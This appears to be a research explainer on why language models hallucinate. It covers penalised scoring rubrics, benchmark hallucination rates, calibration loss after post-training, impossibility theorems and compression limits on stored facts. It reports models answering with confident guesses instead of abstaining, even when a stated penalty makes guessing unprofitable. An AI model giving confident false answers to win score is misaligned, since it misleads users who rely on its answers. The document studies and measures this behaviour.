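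With a closed rubric, the answers do not depend on the penalty, so the scores at L = 0 and L = 1 determine the scores at every other L. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.71 at L = 0 and 0.43 at L = 1, so it answered 28% of the questions wrongly. Its score at L = 3 is therefore 0.71 − 3 × 0.28 = −0.13. The closed-rubric columns for L = 3 and L = 9 below are calculated this way. Rounding in the published scores could put these figures off by up to 0.03 at L = 3 and 0.1 at L = 9.

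| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Closed, L = 3 | Closed, L = 9 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | −0.13 | −1.8 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with mitigation | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.34 | −0.2 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | −0.83 | −3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with mitigation | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.00 | −0.8 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | −0.92 | −3.7 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
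| with mitigation | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.09 | −1.0 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | −0.53 | −2.3 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| with mitigation | 0.34 | 0.14 | −0.26 | −1.5 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The first column shows that the mitigation lowered the accuracy of all four models by 3 to 13 points, although it also cut their error rates by 10 to 32 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, the mitigation raised every model's score at every penalty, including L = 0.

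The gain at L = 0 needs careful interpretation because the mitigation there is a different procedure. Abstaining has no benefit when errors carry no penalty, so the model was asked to pick the better of its two answers. This raised accuracy by one or two points but required extra calls to the model. The penalty alone is enough to favour the original check, which already improves every closed-rubric score at L = 1. With the open rubric, a developer also no longer has to give up accuracy to do well on the penalised scores.

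Even without the mitigation, stating the rubric changed the models' behaviour. In all but one case they abstained more as the threshold rose, and Grok 4's score at L = 1 went from 0.02 to 0.22. But at L = 3 and L = 9, still without it, all four models abstained too little and had negative open-rubric scores. They would have scored higher by replying "I don't know" to every question.

A score is negative exactly when the share of given answers that are correct is below the threshold t. At L = 9, therefore, fewer than 90% of the answers each model gave were right, even though the prompt made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 90%. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence.

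### Accuracy and hallucination in newer models

If models hallucinated only because they lacked knowledge, the most accurate ones should also hallucinate least. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this by measuring accuracy and hallucination separately. The original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields that include law, health and software engineering. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of L = 1.

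Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. A model that gets 90% of questions right and 9% wrong, and abstains on 1%, has a hallucination rate of 90%. The rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often it gives a false answer overall.

The current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The difference between these figures means that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone,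 has the third lowest, at 8%.

Small models also did well on the older question set. MiniCPM5-1B ranked first in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, with a hallucination rate of 1%. This fits Kalai and colleagues' suggestion, in OpenAI's 2025 post, that a small model may be able to recognize its limits more easily. A model with no Māori can decline any question in Māori, while one with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. But a low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence that a model can make such estimates well, because a model that declines every question has a rate of zero.

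Successive releases also show that a higher score does not guarantee a lower hallucination rate. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet measured on the benchmark, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. The rate for Claude Opus 4.7 was 36%. Anthropic's later Opus 5 was less cautious than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Its net score rose by 7 points, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

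The choice of penalty can decide whether a new model counts as an improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, against 65.4% and 63.6% for Fable 5. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 percentage points more correct answers and 1.8 points more wrong ones. It is therefore more accurate, but the two models tie at a penalty of L = 1. At L = 3, Fable 5.1 would score about −4 and Fable 5 about −1.

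### How post-training changes calibration

Accuracy scoring affects training most directly when developers use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. Suppose a base model assigns probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% to three possible dates for an event, and these match each date's real chance of being right. If the model draws its answer from these probabilities, it is correct 34.5% of the time (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25²). If it always gives the first date, it is correct 40% of the time. A reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else therefore pushes the model towards always giving the first date.

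Before this training, repeated sampling would have shown a confidence of 40%. After it, repeated sampling shows 100%, but only 40% of the answers are right. The model has become more accurate but has lost its correctness calibration. A user who asks twice now gets the same answer, so they can't detect a guess from varied answers, as they could when DeepSeek-V3 guessed Kalai's birthday.

Experiments broadly agree with this prediction. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 provided early evidence, now mainly of historical interest. On a multiple-choice test, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues later found the same pattern for open-ended answers. Base models were calibrated when the researchers grouped answers by meaning, and reinforcement learning for instruction-following damaged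 this calibration.

Models' stated confidence was also poorly calibrated in the first results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Most models had calibration errors above 70%, and none scored above 30% on accuracy. Those models are now out of date, and Kalai and colleagues add that calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that gives only wrong answers, each with a stated confidence of 0%, has no calibration error.

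Post-training does not have to make a model guess more. Models learn to abstain, and how often they do so depends on what developers reward. According to GPT-5 system card figures quoted in OpenAI's post, GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions and answered 26% wrongly, while o4-mini abstained on 1% and answered 75% wrongly.

### Do incentives explain where hallucination starts?

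Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors themselves to pretraining and only their persistence to scoring. OpenAI also acknowledges in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A base model invents birthdays before anyone has scored its answers, but this would count against their theory only if it claimed that scoring causes the errors in the first place.

The claim about persistence is more open to dispute. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scores influence developers' choices of data, architecture and algorithms, which is plausible. But the Nature experiment changed only prompts and scoring. It did not compare a model trained for accuracy with an otherwise identical one trained with penalties for errors, so it shows which technique would score higher on a benchmark, but not how much hallucination benchmarks have caused.

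The differences between models suggest that other causes matter as well, since an incentive that pushes all developers in one direction can't explain why some of them resist it. Developers compete on many of the same leaderboards, yet hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience v1.1 range from 4% to well over 50%. OpenAI also released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini.

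The incentive to guess also varies with the question. In the birthday world, guessing on all 200 unknown birthdays raises accuracy by only 0.05 points. A developer would hardly notice the gain, and a model in training would be rewarded about once in 365 attempts. The incentive is much larger when the model has partial knowledge, such as when it can narrow a date down to two years. Accuracy scoring may therefore explain confident guesses of this kind better than it explains invented birthdays, where the main problem is that nothing rewards the model for abstaining.

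The negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9 are even harder to explain by incentives alone. The prompts in that experiment stated the penalty for errors, and the models still answered too often. Earlier incentives may have trained them to guess regardless of instructions. Or the models may have been unable to identify which of their answers were unreliable. In that case, better incentives would help only if the model has some internal signal that it doesn't know the answer.

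Open rubrics also don't cover most ordinary chatbot use because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely say how sure the model should be before it answers. Even a model that follows stated penalties perfectly needs a default for questions without them.

### Is hallucination unavoidable?

OpenAI argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain, although its accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions can't be answered. Other researchers have proved theorems that seem to contradict this, but each theorem assumes a property that a model loses by abstaining. Kalai and Vempala's bound, for example, assumes generative calibration.

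In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) study a generator that is given a list of candidate languages and more and more valid statements from one of them, without being told which. A language here is any infinite set of strings, and those strings are its valid statements. The generator must eventually produce only valid statements. They also require breadth, which means that the generator can produce every valid statement. They prove that for many lists of candidates, a large class of generators, including models that predict the next token, cannot meet both requirements.

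For example, suppose the statements are whole numbers. One candidate language contains all of them. Each of the others contains every even number but only the odd numbers up to a limit, which differs by language. Suppose the largest odd number seen so far is 101. If the generator produces 103, it makes an error in the language whose limit is 101. If it never produces an odd number above 101, it misses valid statements in the language without a limit. More examples do not identify the correct language, because any finite sample fits both the unlimited language and one with a high enough limit. A generator that produces only even numbers makes no errors, but it lacks breadth.

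This agrees with OpenAI's answer more than it contradicts it, because a model can avoid errors by covering less, for example by abstaining. The theorem also assumes that the generator sees only valid statements. Kalavasis and colleagues show that the conflict disappears for every countable list of candidates if the generator also sees examples labelled as invalid, such as 103 marked as not belonging. They suggest that post-training feedback can provide such examples. In practice, this feedback is of limited use for arbitrary facts, because someone would have to supply a correction for each one.

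*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) treats a model as a collection of components that each hold partial knowledge and compete to shape the answer, like bidders in an auction. It proves that no method of combining the components can always meet four requirements: represent their knowledge truthfully, neither add nor lose information, reveal all the relevant knowledge, and give the best answer that this knowledge allows.

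One of the proofs concerns how transformers, the usual architecture for language models, add up scores before turning them into probabilities. Suppose one component gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and another gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. Averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling gives the first answer 56%, which is more than either component gave it. This extra confidence may be justified if the two components rely on independent evidence, but it is not if they rely on the same evidence.

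Karpowicz's conclusion applies only when all four properties are required at once. A model that replies "I don't know" while some of its components hold relevant knowledge does not reveal that knowledge, so it lacks one of the properties and the theorem does not rule it out. The theorem also concerns any answer that goes beyond the components' combined knowledge, which is a wider category than confident falsehoods. It does not show that a model must state a false birthday when none of its components has any information about the date.

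None of these results rules out a model that never hallucinates, but in practice it is hard to get a model to abstain on the right questions. In the Nature experiment, checking two answers against each other still left between 9% and 20% of all questions with a wrong answer under the closed rubric. Two random guesses at a birthday would agree only once in 365 attempts, so the check should catch almost all errors of that kind. Some of the remaining errors may come from questions with few plausible answers, where two guesses can easily match. In other cases the model may consistently give the same false answer, and neither unseen facts nor a reward for guessing explains why it gives that one.

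## Compression: why limited memory produces confident errors

A model could give the same false answer every time because its record of what is true is imperfect. In compression accounts, the model has read every fact, without errors, but lacks the memory to record them all exactly. The best record it can keep resembles a data structure that programmers have used since the 1970s.

### Bloom filters

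A Bloom filter, which Burton Howard Bloom proposed in 1970, is a compact record of a list that can be used only to check whether an entry is on the list. It starts as a row of bits, all set to 0. To add an entry, a program applies several hash functions, which are fixed formulas that turn any text into seemingly random positions in the row. It then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an entry, the program looks at the bits at that entry's positions. If any of them is 0, the entry is not on the list. If they are all 1, the program treats the entry as being on the list.

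A Bloom filter accepts everything on the list, because no step changes a 1 back to a 0. It also accepts some entries that are not on the list, when listed entries have set all the same bits. Google Chrome once used a Bloom filter to screen web addresses for malicious sites. When an address matched, the browser ran a full check, which caught the false alarms. A language model that answers from memory has no full list to check against.

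Accepting a few false matches saves a lot of space. *ZOR filters* (2026), a paper on newer designs, gives the theoretical minimum as log₂(1/ε) bits per entry for a false-positive rate of ε, and reports that Bloom filters use about 44% more. At a rate of 1%, the minimum is 6.6 bits and a Bloom filter needs about 9.6, however long the entry is. An 80-character web address takes 640 bits to write out but adds only 9.6 bits to the filter.

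### A language model as a membership tester

Guo and Li (ICML 2026) treat a model's memory for arbitrary facts as a generalised Bloom filter, which they call a membership tester. Training takes the set of true claims, K, and produces a memory state, W, which in a language model is the parameters. A query takes W and any plausible claim and returns a score from 0 to 1 estimating the probability that the claim is true. A Bloom filter is the special case that returns only 0 or 1.

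In this notation, the memory budget is the mutual information I(W;K). In the toy world, K is the set of 1,000 true birthday claims.

Most of the assumptions make the model's task easier. The closed-world assumption removes the gaps in the data that cause errors in the calibration account. Training can also use any algorithm and unlimited computation. But the true claims are a random subset of the plausible ones, so no pattern helps the model identify them. Any errors that remain under the best possible training must come from limited memory.

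### The least memory a fact requires

Suppose the toy model has 2,000 bits of memory, or 2 bits per birthday. Storing all 1,000 dates would take about 8,500 bits, but 2,000 bits are enough for the model to accept every true claim. The scheme uses an endless series of numbered sheets, each listing all 365,000 claims with a random quarter marked as accepted. Training searches for the first sheet that marks all 1,000 true claims as accepted, and stores only that sheet's number. To check a claim, the model looks it up on that sheet. The sheets don't count towards the model's memory because a shared source of random numbers can recreate them whenever the model needs them.

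The probability that a sheet marks all the true claims is (1/4)^1,000, so the search goes through about 4^1,000 sheets. Writing down a number of that size takes about 2,000 bits. The chosen sheet also marks about a quarter of the false claims, or about 91 of the 364 false dates for each person.

No other method can do much better, because a memory state that accepts a quarter of all claims suits only about one in 4^1,000 of the possible sets of true claims. So a model with far fewer than 4^1,000 states would have no suitable state for most of these sets.

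Guo and Li prove a general version of both halves of this argument, which covers scores between 0 and 1 and a wide range of error measures. In the limit where there are many true claims but they form a vanishing share of the plausible ones, the minimum memory per fact is

KL(scores of true claims ‖ scores of false claims).

This is the smallest divergence between two score distributions that keeps the errors within given limits. In the example with sheets, a true claim is accepted with probability 1 and a false claim with probability 1/4, so the divergence is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A model with no memory of the facts gives true and false claims the same distribution of scores, so the divergence is zero, and separating the two distributions takes memory.

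A second theorem predicts the scores. If only one pair of distributions reaches the minimum memory use, the scores of any series of models that approaches this minimum must approach that pair. Both theorems apply in the limit of very rare facts, and the toy world is close to that limit. With one true claim in 365, the exact minimum is 1.994 bits per fact for a model that accepts a quarter of the false claims.

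### Why some false claims score exactly like facts

When a model judges claims, the cross-entropy loss on a true claim with score x is −log₂ x, and the loss on a false claim is −log₂(1 − x). The loss is infinite if a true claim scores 0 or a false claim scores 1. Guo and Li prove that exactly one pair of score distributions is optimal for this loss. All true claims have the same score. A fraction q of the false claims have exactly that score too, and the other false claims score zero. The divergence between these distributions is log₂(1/q), so a model with b bits per fact has

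q = 2^(−b).

Giving doubtful claims an intermediate score does not help. A false claim should score above zero only if some true claims have the same score. If some false claims scored 40% and no true claim did, every claim with that score would be false, and lowering their score to zero would reduce the loss without using more memory. Guo and Li's proof also shows that the true claims should not be spread over several scores. They find the best scores for true claims given any scores for false ones, then show that false claims can optimally take only two values, zero and one higher score.

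The table applies the formula to the toy world. The last two columns apply when true and false claims have equal total weight in training, for example because there are equal numbers of each. The shared score that minimises the loss is then 1/(1 + q).

| Memory per fact | False dates sharing the true date's score, per person | Shared score | Average loss per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 364 | 50% | 1.00 bits |
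| 1 bit | 182 | 67% | 0.69 bits |
| 2 bits | 91 | 80% | 0.45 bits |
| 4 bits | 23 | 94% | 0.17 bits |
| 6 bits | 5.7 | 98% | 0.06 bits |
| 8.5 bits | 1.0 | 99.7% | 0.01 bits |

With more memory, fewer false dates get a high score, but that score is higher, so the errors become rarer and more confident. Each extra bit also reduces the loss by less. The first two bits lower it by 0.55, while going from 6 bits to 8.5 lowers it by less than 0.05. Guo and Li argue that training to minimise total loss will therefore leave the last few errors uncorrected.

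At 8.5 bits, about one false date per person still has the same score as the true one. A table of dates could use the same 8.5 bits per person and contain no false ones, because everyone has exactly one birthday. In Guo and Li's setting, the true claims are a random subset, so a person could have several true dates or none, and an exact record takes about 10 bits per fact. The formula also slightly overstates the errors here because it is a limit for very rare facts. With one true claim in 365, an optimal tester with 8.5 bits would accept about one false date for every two people.

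A model could instead use its 2,000 bits to store 235 of the birthdays exactly, and give every date for the other 765 people a score of 50%. Its average loss would be 0.77 bits, compared with 0.45 for the model that confuses a quarter of the false dates with true ones. The claim that compression causes errors fits both models equally well. Guo and Li's theorem shows that cross-entropy loss favours the model that confuses dates, and it gives the number of confused claims for any amount of memory.

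The theorem could also explain why a model gives the same false answer repeatedly. Suppose a model with 8.5 bits per fact is asked about someone its training text never mentions, and answers with a date that has the high score. In the closed world, all 365 dates for this person count as false, and each has about a 1-in-362 chance of having that score. For about 37% of such people, exactly one date has the high score, so the model would give that date every time. The check in the Nature experiment, which compares two answers, would not catch this error.

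How confident these errors are depends on the training examples. With 2 bits per fact, and with true and false claims each given half the total weight, the shared score is 80%. If training instead used all 365,000 claims equally often, the best shared score would be 1/92, or about 1.1%, because only one in 92 of the claims with that score is true. The theorem determines how many false claims share the facts' score, but that score is high only if training gives true claims much more weight than their share of all plausible claims.

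### Why a threshold cannot remove the errors

A developer might try to remove hallucinations by accepting only claims that score above a threshold. In the 2-bit example, any threshold below 80% accepts all 1,000 true dates along with 91,000 false ones, and any threshold above 80% rejects them all. Rejecting half of the high-scoring claims at random would leave 500 true dates and 45,500 false ones, so the proportion of errors would stay the same.

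A tester designed to accept fewer facts can do better. Guo and Li derive the minimum memory for any procedure that accepts or rejects claims, including a series of checks that ends in a single score. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* gives a simple bound of the same kind. If a is the fact acceptance rate, f is the false-positive rate and b is the memory per fact in bits, then in the limit of rare facts

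f ≥ 2^(−(b + h(a))/a),

where h(a) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability a. When the model accepts every fact, h(a) is zero and the bound is again 2^(−b). The table shows what the bound allows in the toy world with 2 bits per fact.

| Fact acceptance rate | True dates accepted | Lowest false-positive rate | False dates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 25% | 91,000 |
| 80% | 800 | 9.5% | about 34,000 |
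| 50% | 500 | 1.6% | about 5,700 |
| 20% | 200 | 0.008% | about 29 |

A model with only 2 bits per fact could therefore be very reliable if it rejected four-fifths of the true claims. But each row of the table describes a different tester. Raising the threshold on a model that already minimises cross-entropy loss can't move it from the first row to the last, because its scores don't distinguish the best-remembered facts from the rest.

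Guo and Li conclude that a tester cannot have a false-positive rate of zero unless it rejects everything or has unlimited memory, but this applies when the number of plausible claims grows without limit. In the finite toy world, the model that stores 235 birthdays exactly could abstain on the other 765 and never hallucinate. Limited memory therefore does not force a model to hallucinate about birthdays, but it leads to hallucination here because partial information about every fact gives a lower loss than exact knowledge of a few.

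Comparing several scores can also reveal more than checking one score against a threshold. In the 2-bit example, 92 dates for the same person each score 80%, although only one can be right. Examining all 365 scores would show that the model had not identified the date. Guo and Li's threshold result covers procedures that use only the score of the claim in question. Separate experiments would be needed to determine whether a model's internal activity contains other signs of error.

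### Experiments with random strings and ISBNs

Guo and Li tested whether ordinary training finds the solution that their theorem predicts. In the first experiment, the facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. They trained two-layer transformers with 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters to give these strings high scores and all others low scores. Each pass through the data combined all the true strings with an equal number of new false ones, so over 30,000 passes each model trained on about 450 million strings labelled false.

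Most false strings ended up with scores near zero, but some had scores as high as the true strings, as the theorem predicts. To measure the fit, Guo and Li calculated the smallest divergence between true and false scores compatible with each model's losses. The measured divergence was about 12% above this minimum. Every model must lie above it, so the evidence for the theory is the small size of the gap.

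In a follow-up run with equal weights, the measured divergence was 1.81 bits per string and the minimum was 1.61. An optimal tester with the same losses would give 33% of false strings the same score as the true ones. When Guo and Li gave true strings four times as much weight, the minimum fell to 1.31 bits and that share rose to 40%. The extra weight therefore left the models with less information about which strings were true. Guo and Li suggest that training should emphasise rejecting false claims instead.

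The models stored close to 2 bits per parameter. Recording the set of strings exactly would take about 58 bits per string, so even the largest model had far too little memory for that.

The match was weaker in some conditions. When true strings had little weight, the scores of both true and false strings spread out instead of forming sharp peaks. Guo and Li also made true strings more common, to test the assumption that facts are rare. The measured divergence was 12–20% above the minimum when 0.3% or 3% of all possible strings were true, and 40–45% above it when 30% were. True strings were also rare in the main experiment, though the paper's figure for their density, 0.3%, conflicts with its description of the strings. 15,145 true strings would be a far smaller share of the 26¹⁵ possible strings of 15 letters.

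The second experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, an open model from Alibaba with 2 billion parameters. Guo and Li fine-tuned it with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. The model learned 10,000 facts, which were either random 13-digit IDs or the ISBNs of real books. To create false ISBNs, they kept the first four digits of a real one, randomised the next eight and recalculated the final check digit.

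In all twelve runs, the divergence was 14–22% above the minimum. The scores matched the predicted shape less closely than in the first experiment, which Guo and Li attribute mainly to the limits of LoRA. The ISBN runs were no further from the minimum than the random-ID runs. Guo and Li take this to suggest that pretraining speeds up learning without changing the trade-off between memory and error. However, the design makes that result likely, because the false ISBNs copied the most obvious patterns in the real ones.

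The number of trainable parameters was a poor guide to how much the model stored. It stored about 0.27 bits per added parameter with the smaller LoRA setting and 0.17 with the larger one, roughly a tenth of the figure for the transformers trained from scratch. Doubling the added parameters from 104,448 to 208,896 raised the information stored per fact only from about 2.8 bits to 3.6. This supports Guo and Li's decision to define the budget by the information the parameters hold about the facts.

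Both experiments show that gradient-based training can come close to the predicted solution when the task matches the theorem. They used a single random seed, so they do not show how much the results vary between runs. Their models also trained directly on judging claims, which is not how developers train chatbots.

### Pretraining without labelled falsehoods

The theorem assumes a loss that penalises high scores on labelled false claims. Pretraining has no such labels, so it discourages false statements only indirectly.

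This difference removes the theorem's main prediction in the toy world. Suppose a model with 2 bits per birthday has to generate the date after each person's name. Without any memory of the dates, its loss would be 8.5 bits per date. With 2 bits, the loss can't average less than 6.5 bits, but two very different models reach that minimum:

- The first model narrows every birthday down to a quarter of the dates and gives each of them about 1.1%.
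- The second stores 235 birthdays exactly and spreads its probability over all 365 dates for everyone else. Its average loss is 0.765 × 8.5, which is also 6.5 bits.

The pretraining loss does not favour either model. Neither puts a high probability on a single false date, and repeated sampling would reveal their uncertainty. For generated text, limited memory therefore implies errors, but not the pattern of confident errors that Guo and Li derive for judgements.

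Post-training can introduce labelled falsehoods. A grader may mark a model's wrong answers, and some developers train models to estimate whether a statement is true. Guo and Li's loss fits that kind of training better, although graders are unlikely to cover most arbitrary facts.

### Answering a question instead of judging a claim

*The Cost of Compression* applies the same branch of information theory to a model that must name an answer. In its setting, there are N questions with A equally likely answers each. The model reads the answers to M questions and stores at most B bits about them. Its error rate over all N questions is at least

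(M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/A).

The first term covers questions whose answers appeared in the training data, and the second covers the rest, where the model can only guess. Here δ(r) is the lowest possible error rate with r bits of memory per answer. When r is below log₂ A, it satisfies log₂ A − h(δ) − δ log₂(A − 1) = r. With log₂ A bits per answer, which is 8.5 bits for birthdays, the model can store every answer exactly and the first term is zero. With less memory, it must get some answers wrong even though they appeared in the training data.

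With 2 bits per birthday, δ is about 66%. The best possible model gives the right date for about 344 of the 1,000 people and a wrong one for the other 656. A different set of numbered sheets, each giving every person one random date, can produce this result. Training searches about 2^2,000 sheets and picks the one with the most correct dates. The model then gives the same date whenever someone asks about the same person. Nothing on the sheet indicates which dates are right, so this kind of compression also produces consistent false answers.

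The model that stores 235 birthdays exactly and abstains on the rest gives no wrong answers, but its accuracy is 23.5%, against 34.4% for the model that always answers. If each wrong answer loses one point, the abstaining model averages 0.235 points per question and the other averages −0.31. The two models score equally when the penalty is about 0.17 points per wrong answer. In this example, the scoring rule determines whether limited memory leads to abstention or to false answers.

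Abstention also takes memory. The figure of 235 assumes that a fixed rule decides whose birthdays the model stores, such as the first 235 names in alphabetical order. *The Cost of Compression* notes that if the stored questions can be any subset, the model needs additional memory to record which ones they are. For an arbitrary subset of the 1,000 people, this record would leave room in the 2,000 bits for only about 160 birthdays. A real model's training text largely determines which facts it learns, so a model that abstains correctly may have to use some of its memory to record which facts it has stored.

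The paper also shows that additional facts need not harm a model with limited memory. If the model can choose what to store, it can ignore the new facts, and its lowest possible error rate over all the questions does not rise. But its error rate on the facts it has read increases if it has to divide a fixed memory evenly among more of them.

### Imperfect training and structured facts

Real training may fall well short of the optimum. The lower bounds on memory apply to every model, however it is trained. The prediction that some false claims score exactly like facts is less secure, because it applies only to models close to the minimum. A poorly trained model might spread its scores widely enough for a threshold to remove some errors, but it would also make more errors than an optimal model with the same memory.

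Real facts also have more structure than random subsets. Even the rule that each person has one birthday saves about 1.4 bits per fact, because a table of dates takes less memory than an exact record of a random subset. Other rules let a model infer claims it never read. Some claims missing from the training data are then true, so the closed-world assumption no longer holds. But the model must store the rules in the same parameters as the facts, which can leave less memory for birthdays.

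## Compression: how rules and facts compete for a model's memory

Even with billions of parameters, a large language model may run short of memory for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Whether it does depends on how many bits each parameter can hold and how much of that capacity is used for such facts during training.

### How many bits a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured models' capacity by training them on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. The employer determined the city of work. Allen-Zhu and Li chose the other five details at random, so a model could learn them only by memorising them. Excluding the name, each biography contained 47.6 bits of information.

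The researchers calculated how much a model had stored from its loss on the words that carry the facts. For example, a birth date had 67,200 possible values, so a model with no memory of the date can only guess among them, which gives a loss of about 16 bits. If training lowers that loss to 4 bits, the model has stored about 12 bits of information about the date.

The models used the GPT-2 design, had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and trained on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, peak storage was at least 2 bits per parameter regardless of the model's depth or width, and no model exceeded 2.3. With only 100 repetitions, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Other common designs also came close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 repetitions.

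In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings, which leave a model nothing to learn except the strings themselves. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 704 bits. As the training sets grew, the models stored more information, until the amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.9 million parameters stored 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. Using 32-bit numbers for the parameters instead of 16-bit ones raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

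The two figures differ partly because Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts their models learned, while Morris and colleagues count everything a model retains about its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn the sentences around those facts, which their figure excludes.

Repetition mattered in both experiments. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings per step, so each string in a set of 8 million appeared about 256 times. The model they examined stored only about 55% as much from that set as from smaller ones, and they expected it to store more with further training.

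### What a billion parameters could hold

The table applies these figures to a model with one billion parameters. A birthday takes 8.5 bits, and a full biography, including the name, takes about 50. The calculation extrapolates, since the largest models in Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiments had about half a billion parameters.

| Training | Bits per parameter | Birthdays | Full biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
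| Random strings, many repetitions | 3.6 | 420 million | 72 million |
| Each fact shown 1,000 times | 2 | 235 million | 40 million |
| The same, then parameters rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 82 million | 14 million |
| Each fact shown 100 times | 1 | 117 million | 20 million |
| The same, with seven-eighths of the text unlearnable | 0.05 | 6 million | 1 million |

Developers often round a model's parameters to make it cheaper to run. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits reduced capacity very little, while rounding to 4 bits after training removed more than half. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that models of up to 96.6 million parameters learn rare facts more slowly when pretrained with 4-bit numbers.

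These totals are large, but they apply only if a model uses all its memory for one kind of fact. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could retain about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 training tokens.

Much of that text is repetitive or predictable, so the comparison does not show how many facts the model must lose. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain, assuming that those 20.5 billion words hold less than 0.7 bits of knowledge each. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. These estimates are so far apart that it is unclear whether the largest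 models lack the capacity to store the facts people ask about.

A model can also fail to use the capacity it has. In the experiment behind the table's last row, seven-eighths of the training text described people from a pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared once or not at all. The model saw each useful fact in the remaining text 100 times, but stored only a twentieth as many bits of useful knowledge as it did without the extra biographies. Those biographies slowed its learning of the useful facts rather than filling its memory, since it learned almost nothing about the people in them. After 1,000 showings of each useful fact, the model came within a factor of 1.3 of what it had stored after 100 showings without the extra biographies.

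When the extra text instead repeated facts about 1,000 people, it did no harm. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that adding a special token to the start of each useful biography reduced the loss of capacity from twentyfold to twofold. A model can therefore fail to learn a fact it has room for if training doesn't repeat that fact enough.

### Why frequent knowledge comes first

Guo and Li note that developers use training methods that discourage pure memorisation. They also argue that language and reasoning take precedence over arbitrary facts because learning language and reasoning reduces the loss more.

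A rough calculation shows how large this advantage can be. Storing a birthday takes 8.5 bits of memory and reduces loss by up to 8.5 bits each time the date appears. If the date appears 20 times in the training text, each bit of memory reduces loss by up to 20 bits. A grammatical rule might take 1,000 bits and reduce loss by only 0.01 bits per sentence. Over 10 million sentences, though, that adds up to 100,000 bits, or 100 for each bit of memory, so a model that can't store both would reduce its loss more by storing the rule.

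Morris and colleagues saw a related change when they trained models on web text. The models memorised individual passages when the dataset was small enough to fit within their capacity. With larger datasets, they retained less about each passage and began to predict new text better. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for every passage has to store what the passages have in common.

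*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops this reasoning into a theory of the order in which models learn. In this theory, a compressed copy of the training text has two parts, the trained model and a record of whatever the model fails to predict. A small model shortens the whole copy most by first capturing patterns that occur in every sentence, such as syntax, then common facts, and then rarer ones.

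In their mathematical model, a few facts are very common and new rare ones keep appearing as the text grows. Their bound on the avoidable loss has a syntax part, proportional to 1/N for N training sentences, and a knowledge part, proportional to 1/N^(1−α). α lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when new facts appear faster. If α is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in text divides the syntax part by about 100 but the knowledge part by only about 10.

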